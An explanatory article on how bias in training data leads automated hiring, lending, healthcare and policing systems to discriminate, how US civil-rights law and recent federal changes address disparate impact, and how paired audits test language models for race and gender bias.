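# Bias in AI training data, the discrimination it causes, and how civil-rights law and guidance address it

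## What is algorithmic discrimination, and what does US civil-rights law forbid?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or impact based on a protected characteristic. These systems screen job applications, score borrowers, vet tenants and select patients for extra care. Most contain no rule about race or sex, but they can still produce unequal results because they learn from records of how people were treated in the past. Since 1971, US civil-rights law has had a doctrine for rules that look neutral but have unequal results. The federal government now argues that this doctrine, as its own agencies long applied it, is unconstitutional.

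A model of this kind learns from recorded examples, called training data. A lender might have records of 200,000 old loans. Each record contains the facts known at the time of application, such as income and existing debts, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict ("repaid" or "defaulted"). A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The lender then enters a new application and gets an estimated chance of default. The procedure does not check whether the labels are right. If the label is a human decision, such as "hired", the model learns to predict what recruiters did, including decisions that reflected prejudice as well as those that reflected good judgement.

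A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute. The main employment law covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, other laws add age and disability, and the credit law also covers marital status and income from public assistance. Even if a developer leaves all of these out of a model's inputs, the model may still sort people by them through proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic. Chiraag Bains, a civil-rights lawyer and former White House official, gives the standard example of ZIP codes in a 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition. Americans of different races still live largely apart, so a model that gives weight to ZIP codes also gives weight to race. Surnames and preferred language can work the same way.

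### Three meanings of "bias"

People who argue about algorithmic discrimination use the word "bias" in three different senses, and much of their disagreement is about what the word means. Statisticians use it to mean systematic error. For example, a model that predicts 20% of a group's borrowers will default, when 10% do, is biased against that group. In everyday use, bias usually means unequal outcomes, such as a system approving a smaller share of one group than of another, whatever the reason. Lawyers use it as shorthand for unlawful discrimination, which depends on what a statute forbids and can't be established from approval rates alone.

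Each of these can occur without the others. Suppose a lender's model predicts default equally well for every group, and approves fewer applicants from one of them because its members have lower incomes and default more often. The outcomes are unequal and there is no systematic error; whether the lender has broken the law depends on further facts. A model that underrates everybody from small towns makes a statistical error and probably breaks no civil-rights law, unless small-town residence happens to be a proxy. And an employer that equalises pass rates by setting a lower pass mark for one race has removed the unequal outcome and acted unlawfully, since the employment provisions in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* forbid different cut-off scores by race or sex. So when a vendor calls its product unbiased and a rejected applicant calls it biased, both may be right. (The vendor's claim also needs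 a second look, because "accurate" means accurate about the label, which may be a poor record of the thing that matters.)

### Griggs and the two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and a plaintiff alleging it must normally prove intent. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than others, and some statutes make this unlawful unless the practice is justified. Disparate impact entered American law through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971).

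Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them black. Until 1965 the company let black employees work only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any of the other four departments. It dropped that policy when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect, but began requiring a high-school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also added two general aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor. A footnote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gives figures on how such requirements affected black and white people. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates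 had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, and the company's practice of paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school was some evidence for that view. The Supreme Court let that finding stand but ruled unanimously against the company, holding that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Duke Power lost because its justification for the requirements was weak. It had adopted them without studying whether they predicted job performance, and white employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform well and win promotions.

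Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in the ruling that the Act does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that Congress wanted to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". Employers could therefore keep a test that measured ability to do the work, even if its pass rates differed by race. In machine-learning terms, the diploma was a proxy for race, because segregated schools had tied the two together. The employer had no evidence that a diploma predicted much about how well someone would do the job.

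### The three-step test, applied to a résumé screener

Courts turned *Griggs* into a three-step procedure in which the burden of proof shifts between the parties, and in 1991 Congress wrote a version of it into Title VII. To illustrate, in a hypothetical case a retailer receives 2,000 applications for store-manager jobs, half from men and half from women, and all the applicants meet the minimum qualifications. A model trained on past applications, with "hired" as its label, scores each résumé, and recruiters read only those above a cut-off. The model passes 400 men and 240 women. The selection rates are therefore 40% and 24%, and the impact ratio, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.6. Under regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.

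A rejected woman who sues must first show that a particular practice caused the disparity. Courts compare those selected with the people qualified and available for the job, not with the general population, and they usually want a gap that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The gap here easily meets that standard. Identifying the practice is harder with software. If the model weighs 300 inputs, it is unclear which of them counts as the practice. An exception in Title VII could help her. A court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis".

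The retailer must then prove that the screener is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The obvious evidence would be that applicants with higher scores turn out to be better managers. Evidence that the scores match past hiring decisions should not be enough under *Griggs*, because it shows only that the model imitates the recruiters. The statute does not define this standard, and how much proof it requires is disputed. *Griggs* required a "manifest relationship" to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on law, sets a much lower standard. Under it, a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures are presumed to be job-related. On that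 reading, the retailer would rarely lose at this step.

Even if the retailer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the retailer refuses to adopt an available alternative that serves its needs with less disparate impact. She might show that the model would pick equally good managers and pass more women if it were retrained on managers' later performance, or if it ignored gaps in employment. This step matters more for software than for aptitude tests, because developers can usually build several models of similar accuracy for the same task.

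The alternative cannot be a lower cut-off for women, for the reason already given. An employer also may not throw out results just because it dislikes them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates outscored the others. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. An employer that audits its screener and finds a gap therefore has to consider both disparate-impact and disparate-treatment liability.

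### Which statute covers which decision

No single US law covers algorithmic discrimination, or discrimination in general. Each statute applies to certain decisions, and the legal basis for disparate-impact claims varies considerably from one statute to another.

| Statute | Decisions it covers | Footing for disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | The statute's own text since 1991 |
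| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment: age | A Supreme Court ruling, *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment, among other things: disability | The statute's own text, on selection criteria that screen out disabled people |
| Fair Housing Act | Sales, rentals and home loans | A Supreme Court ruling of 2015, by five votes to four |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer and business credit | A regulation from 1977 until 2026; now contested |
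| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Programmes that receive federal money: race, colour, national origin | Agency regulations only |

The details of the test, including who must prove what, also vary from one statute to another.

The housing ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit argued that Texas had deepened segregation by steering tax credits for low-income housing towards mostly black inner-city areas and away from white suburbs. More than 92% of the city's tax-credit homes were in census tracts where white residents were a minority. The majority relied mainly on the law's wording, reasoning that a civil-rights statute covers effects when its text refers to the consequences of an action as well as the actor's state of mind. It found such language in the Fair Housing Act, which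 makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. Title VII and the age-discrimination law contain a similar phrase.

The same majority limited the doctrine so that unequal outcomes can start a legal inquiry but cannot decide it on their own. A claim based on a statistical disparity must fail if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that caused it, and defendants must have room to explain the valid interests their policies serve. The justices also doubted the case before them, which they thought might come down to second-guessing a choice between two reasonable ways of allocating the credits.

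The law on credit is unsettled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits and has no catch-all phrase like the one in the housing law. From 1977, however, the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) replaced that passage with one stating that the Act provides for no such test, effective 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which advocates for borrowers, opposes the change in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, on the grounds that committee reports from the 1970s endorse the *Griggs* approach by name and that Congress amended the Act several times afterwards without objecting to the regulation. The history favours NCLC, but the text supports the CFPB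 more than NCLC allows, because the 2015 majority relied heavily on words that the credit law lacks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, calls it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a challenge on 29 October, when another was already pending in Washington. Mortgage lenders remain exposed to claims based on discriminatory effects either way, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans.

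Title VI is the weakest basis for challenging unintentional discrimination. The statute bans discrimination in federally funded programmes, which include many hospitals and universities, but the Supreme Court has interpreted it to cover only intentional discrimination. Agencies banned unintentional discrimination through their own rules, beginning with a 1964 rule against "criteria or methods of administration" that have discriminatory effects. Agencies can also remove these bans, and the Justice Department removed its own in December 2025.

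### Why intent is a poor test for software

A model has no intent, and its developers usually just want accurate predictions. Disparate-treatment law still applies when a developer uses race as an input or deliberately chooses a proxy for it. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has done so, because vendors keep their models secret and some models are opaque even to their developers.

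Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for thousands of companies, and got none of them. He sued Workday, and in July 2024, Bains recounts, a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because there was no sign of intent, but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. Without disparate-impact doctrine, the discrimination case would have ended there. Bains adds that such suits give plaintiffs access to internal documents, which occasionally contain evidence of deliberate discrimination.

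The objection to the doctrine is also stronger when applied to software. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on somebody, so the threat of liability pushes employers to watch racial outcomes and adjust their decisions to them. A developer can do this more precisely than a personnel manager could, by measuring the gap after every training run and tuning the model until it shrinks. The Court in *Griggs* did not have to decide whether such tuning removes an arbitrary barrier or amounts to deciding by race. Some scholars worry instead that existing law does too little. Ralph Richard Banks of Stanford Law School and three co-authors argue that AI may reinforce group inequalities in ways current doctrine is poorly equipped to handle, according to the abstract of their essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in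 an AI-Pervaded World* (2026).

### Statutes, regulations, guidance and executive orders

Much of the recent news on this subject concerns documents that differ greatly in legal force. A statute is an act of Congress that binds employers, lenders and landlords directly. Only Congress can amend it, but courts interpret it and can strike it down if it violates the Constitution.

A regulation, such as Regulation B, is a rule that an agency issues under power a statute gives it. It also has legal force, but the agency can rewrite it, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, and a court can set it aside if it conflicts with the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so neither the CFPB's old view of the credit law nor its new one binds them.

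Guidance is an agency's explanation of how it reads the law and plans to enforce it. It creates no new duties, and the agency can withdraw it quickly, but it can still strongly influence courts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said in 1966 that employment tests had to be job-related, and the Supreme Court adopted that position five years later in *Griggs*.

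An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it. The April 2025 order telling agencies to stop using disparate impact changed what federal officials investigate. The law firm Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* explains to employers that the order did not amend Title VII or overrule *Griggs*. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue.

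The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 is also narrow in reach. According to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note from the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green, it binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Zheliabovskii (2026) reports in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that it leaves private suits intact. The retailer with the résumé screener can expect less federal enforcement than in 2024, but any of the 760 women its model turned away can still sue.

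## How does biased training data produce discriminatory decisions?

The retailer's résumé screener passed a smaller share of women than of men, although nobody had programmed it to. Gaps like this usually come from one or more of five features of the training data. The labels may record past prejudice, or they may measure something other than what the decision-maker wants to know. Some groups may have too few examples. Proxies for a protected trait may remain after a developer deletes the field that records it. And the data may include outcomes only for people who were selected in the past. The best-known cases date from between 2014 and 2019, so they are better evidence of how these mechanisms work than of how current products perform.

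### Labels that record past prejudice

If recruiters turned down women they should have hired, the training data contains well-qualified women labelled "rejected". A model trained to match those labels learns to lower the score for features that distinguish those women's résumés from the men's. New applicants with the same features then get lower scores, which the employer mistakes for a measure of their ability.

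Amazon's experimental résumé tool is the standard example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the project, describes a team that began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each covering some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The team trained the models on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Common skills such as programming languages counted for little, while verbs found more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", counted in a candidate's favour. This makes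 sense, because skills that nearly every applicant lists cannot separate good candidates from bad ones, so training puts weight on other features, including writing style.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the gendered terms neutrally, but could not be sure that other terms would not take their place. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has published a count of women who missed out on a job because of the tool.

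The cause of the bias in Amazon's models is also unclear, because Reuters did not establish which label they used. If the label was "hired" and recruiters had hired women at the same rate as men, a shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself have taught the models to mark women down. If the models instead scored résumés by their resemblance to those of existing engineers, the shortage would have had that effect, even if no recruiter had discriminated. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, favours the second explanation, noting that presumably few Amazon engineers had attended the women's colleges in question.

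### What a cut-off does to a biased record

A model can also discriminate more than the people whose decisions it learned from, as a hypothetical example shows. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. Past managers hired 80% of the qualified applicants in group A, 40% of those in group B, and nobody unqualified. The records therefore contain 400 hires from A and 200 from B, an impact ratio of 0.5.

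A developer trains a model on these records with "hired" as the label. The inputs show whether each applicant is qualified and, through a proxy, which group the applicant belongs to. The model estimates that a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of being hired if they are from A and a 40% chance if they are from B, and that an unqualified applicant has no chance. These estimates exactly match what the managers would have done. The employer then hires everyone with an estimate above 50%, which means all 500 qualified applicants from A and none from B.

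| Rule | Hired from A | Hired from B | Agreement with the old records | Agreement with actual qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past managers | 400 | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| Model with a 50% cut-off | 500 | 0 | 85% | 75% |
| Hire everyone qualified | 500 | 500 | 80% | 100% |

The model's decisions differ from the managers' for 300 people: the 100 qualified applicants in group A whom the managers rejected and the 200 in group B whom they hired. A rule that hires every qualified applicant differs from the managers' decisions for 400 people. A developer who compares the two rules by their accuracy on past decisions will therefore choose the one that rejects everyone in group B.

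A threshold can enlarge a disparity. The managers hired qualified applicants from B at half the rate of those from A, but the model approved none of the qualified applicants from B because their estimates fell below the 50% cut-off. The effect depends on where the cut-off falls. If the managers had hired 90% of the qualified applicants from A and 60% from B, both estimates would have been above 50%, and the model would have approved everyone qualified, leaving no gap. If the employer had instead filled 600 places from the top of the model's ranking, B would have got 100 of them, compared with 200 under the managers.

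Testing a model on the same records also hides the problem. Developers normally hold back part of the data for testing, but that part has the same labels, so the 85% looks like a success. To find the error, they need information from outside the hiring file, such as how good the applicants would have been at the job. But the employer has no performance reviews for the 400 qualified people it never hired.

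### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can cause harm even when it doesn't record anyone's prejudiced decision. Developers often want to predict something that no database contains, such as health or merit, so they choose a recorded quantity that correlates with it. If the relation between the two differs by group, a model can predict the recorded quantity accurately for everyone and still misjudge one group's health or merit.

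The strongest evidence comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use software to pick patients with complex needs for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Unlike most outside researchers, the team had the model's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital referred those between the 55th and 97th to their own doctors for a decision.

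Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The bias came from the label the model was trained to predict, which was each patient's medical costs over the coming year. The model predicted costs about equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations for this gap. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care. Trust and treatment may also differ.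 In a trial that assigned black patients to doctors at random, those who saw a black doctor took up more preventive care. Less of black patients' spending went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. An ill patient who gets little care has a billing record much like a healthier patient's.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker black patients below it until the black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That calculation used patients' actual health, which no model has in advance, so 46.5% is more than a hospital could expect from better software. In a more realistic test, they trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. The table shows the results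 for the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who are black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last, but the last model was worse at finding expensive patients. That matters more for saving money than for helping the sick, and these programmes aim to do both.

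Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band. This is one hospital's experience, but it is a reason for caution when a vendor offers human review as the safeguard.

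The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Few findings in this field come from a product in live use and have been replicated by its maker. Obermeyer and colleagues expect the same fault wherever a convenient measure replaces the real target, such as when police software predicts recorded crime or hiring software predicts supervisors' ratings.

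### Groups missing from the data

Training reduces a model's total error, and a small group contributes little to that total. If the group doesn't follow the same patterns as most people, the model can fit the majority well and still do badly on the minority. Overall accuracy on a test set with the same make-up will not reveal this. If a group makes up 5% of the test set and the model is wrong about 30% of its members and 1% of everyone else, overall accuracy is still about 97.6%.

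In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that commercial software for classifying faces as male or female made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and sorted them by perceived gender and skin type. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% with Microsoft's product, 34.5% with Face++ and 34.7% with IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8%.

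The photographs themselves could have explained the pattern, because the African parliaments' pictures tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the South African members, whose portraits were of consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces. In this group, Microsoft's product still misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women, while making no errors on men or lighter-skinned women.

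*Gender Shades* establishes the disparity more firmly than its cause. None of the companies disclosed its training data, so it is only an inference that the products were trained on too few images of dark-skinned women. The inference is reasonable given the data other developers were using. The two public collections of face images used for comparison in the study were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of one and 7.4% of the other. But a shortage of dark-skinned faces cannot fully explain the disparity, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that something about women's faces, or about how the products recognised women, also played a part. An earlier US government test of nine algorithms had also found lower accuracy on female faces.

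Adding more examples does not always fix the problem, because the records can contain less useful information about some people. A lender may have thousands of files on recent immigrants but still know little about them if their earlier credit history is in another country.

### Proxies that survive deletion of the protected field

Researchers call removing race or sex from the inputs "fairness through unawareness". In a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls this approach naive because proxies for race and sex remain among the inputs.

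Many weak proxies can together reveal an applicant's sex. Suppose that some yes-or-no fact, such as having played a certain sport, is true of 60% of men and 40% of women. Guessing sex from that fact alone will be right 60% of the time. With eleven independent facts of the same strength, guessing the sex that most of them suggest is right about 75% of the time, and with 51 facts about 93%. Real inputs overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice, but each of Amazon's models had 50,000 terms, so editing out "women's" could not ensure that the models ignored sex.

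Training also rewards the use of proxies when the labels are biased. In the example with 2,000 applicants, managers had hired 600 of the 1,000 qualified people. A model with no information about group membership would give each qualified applicant a 60% chance of being hired, and so approve them all. Its accuracy against the old records would be 80%. Adding the proxy raises that to 85%, so a training program that maximises accuracy will use the proxy if it is available.

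The health-care model discriminated even though its developers had excluded race. It used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medicines and detailed past costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost nearly the same, so these inputs already contained nearly everything race could have added to the forecasts of future spending.

A model's approval rates for different groups do not reliably show whether it uses proxies. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel in the totals even though individuals are treated differently. The thesis describes a test for this. An auditor calculates how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently.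 This standard is demanding because any input whose values differ between groups, such as income in a lending model, can reveal the group, whether or not the lender has a good reason to use it. The test therefore finds possible proxies but does not determine whether they are justified, which is also the question in a disparate-impact case.

### Outcomes seen only for people selected earlier

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees performance reviews only for the people it hires. Mistaken approvals therefore get corrected, because defaults appear in the records, but mistaken rejections leave no evidence of the error. The next version of the model then learns from data in which the kind of person it mistakenly rejected is still missing. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's decisions determine the data it receives next.

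Most research on such loops concerns predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use built from a national health survey and a simulated population of the city. Estimated use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the arrest data through an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent police to black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighbourhoods, although estimated drug use was similar across races.

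They next assumed that extra patrols lead officers to record 20% more crime in the targeted places, and fed those records back into the algorithm. The predicted gap between targeted and other places grew steadily. The Markup (2021) reports PredPol's defence that its algorithm uses no race data, which is weak because other data can act as a proxy for race. A better objection, also noted by The Markup, is that the study did not use predictions PredPol had actually given to a police force. Critics could also doubt the estimates of drug crime because they are based on where users live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), responds that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. HRDAG adds that the feedback result does not depend on those estimates.

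Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why the loop occurs. In their simplified model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and chooses where to go each day by drawing a ball from an urn. Red balls stand for A and black balls for B. The officer puts the ball back and, on finding a crime, adds another of the same colour. If the urn holds *n*_A red and *n*_B black balls, and the true crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

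*n*_A λ_A / (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B)

A fair count would give λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). Here, past records also affect the result because they determine where the officer looks. If the true rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random, weighted by the balls in the urn at the start, and the officer never learns that the areas are the same. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually patrols only the 11% area.

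Ensign and colleagues repeated this with Lum and Isaac's figures for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model assigned it all of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error without removing it. Discarding some of the crimes that officers found themselves moved the simulated patrols close to the correct split. Under this filter, if police go to an area 90% of the time, 90% of the crimes they find there are discarded. But the proof assumes that police find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is uneven.

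*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of the later work, which complicates the picture. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. This is the best field evidence available of short-term effects, but the trial did not examine long-term use, and the analysts may have had biases of their own. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that relying on victims' reports does not avoid bias, because districts where people report less get fewer patrols than their crime warrants.

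Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots, and found feedback in both. Predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, less biased, but its bias grew faster. With records of all crimes from 2018 and 2019, both PredPol's algorithm and a standard hot-spot method drifted towards sending too many patrols to white neighbourhoods. So feedback enlarges whatever imbalance the records contain, and the direction of bias found for drug arrests in Oakland does not hold for every city and crime.

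### Is bias only a data problem?

All five mechanisms work through the data, but the people who build a system also choose its label, its cut-off and which new records it learns from. In several of the cases above, those choices changed the results while the data stayed fixed. Obermeyer and colleagues' three models produced different results from the same patients and inputs, and Ensign and colleagues' filter changed the results without changing Oakland's estimated crime rates. These findings are evidence against a common response to such cases, which is that the algorithms are neutral and the data are at fault. Lum and Isaac come close to that response when they write that the flawed systems they discuss were behaving exactly as expected.

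There is also evidence that a standard model can add to the disparity in its training data. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used published scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. In those records, black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score. When they trained an ordinary statistical model on the records, black people were 2.66 times as likely as others to be predicted high-risk. They report the same pattern in 2019 mortgage data, where the racial gap in approvals was wider in a model's predictions than in lenders' decisions. Their explanation is that a model maximising accuracy on a biased label will treat traits correlated with being black as signs of risk.

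That fits the 2,000-applicant example. Sorting people into just two categories, high and low risk, may account for some of the increase. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and expect most decision-making models to be more biased than their data wherever the data reflect social inequality. The evidence does not support so broad a claim, because moving the cut-off can shrink a gap. The experiment also does not establish how COMPAS itself behaves, since its formula is secret.

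In 2022 experiments with classifiers, Hall and colleagues found bias amplification mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than what the model was supposed to predict. Amplification also correlated with the model's capacity (roughly, how complex a pattern it can fit) and with overconfidence. In policing, Chapman and colleagues argued in 2022 that the model is the source of the bias, because hot spots formed even when they fed PredPol's algorithm randomly scattered crimes. Semsar and colleagues are unconvinced. The simulation sent police to only ten areas, so some places were bound to stand out, and no hot spots formed when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback, even though they used the same model.

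Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the field cannot yet predict a model's bias from its training data. Developers can estimate a large model's overall error fairly well before an expensive training run, but they have no comparable method for bias, so they measure it afterwards and try to patch it. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company left the model unchanged and added words like "black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them.

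Biderman and colleagues consider a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics do. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to those statistics does not work, and no known training method produces the desired result. The problem is harder for language models, which go through several stages of training, any of which may increase or reduce bias.

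The argument is most persuasive for such large, general-purpose systems. With a narrow model like the health-care score, someone who knew that hospitals spend less on black patients could have predicted that using cost as the label would disadvantage those patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues had to train the alternative models to find out by how much.

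## Do language models treat people differently by race, gender or dialect?

Unlike the retailer's résumé screener, which learned from one employer's records, a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. An employer with no hiring records can therefore ask it to assess applicants. Associations in that text with a name, a college or a way of speaking can then affect the answer. Developers also train the model further, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. This can remove an association, mask it so that it appears only in some situations, or reverse it.

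Results vary by model and by test. In the largest résumé test, a model from 2023 favoured white and male applicants, while later models mostly showed no gap or a small one in favour of black and female applicants. Some tests that use dialect or neighbourhood instead of names to signal race or ethnicity still find that models treat black and Hispanic people worse.

### How a paired test works

Nearly all the evidence comes from paired tests. The method began in labour economics, where researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one such experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. To test a language model, researchers submit the same résumé, loan file or medical case more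 than once, changing only the name, the stated race or sex, or the dialect. If the answers differ consistently, the changed detail must be the cause.

A paired test therefore looks for something close to disparate treatment. It does not measure disparate impact: a model can give identical answers to identical résumés and still mark down career breaks, which are more common among women. Nor does it establish whether high scores predict good work, or how a vendor's finished product behaves once the vendor has added its own instructions and filters. (None of the audits below tested the software at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.)

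Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so researchers need to know how often that happens before they test for bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes one clinical system that changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If swapping the patient's race changes the answer no more often than repeating the question does, the test has found no evidence of bias.

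### Hiring

Two hiring audits from autumn 2026 had conflicting results. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. They asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral), acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior human-resources expert, to estimate a salary for each candidate. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

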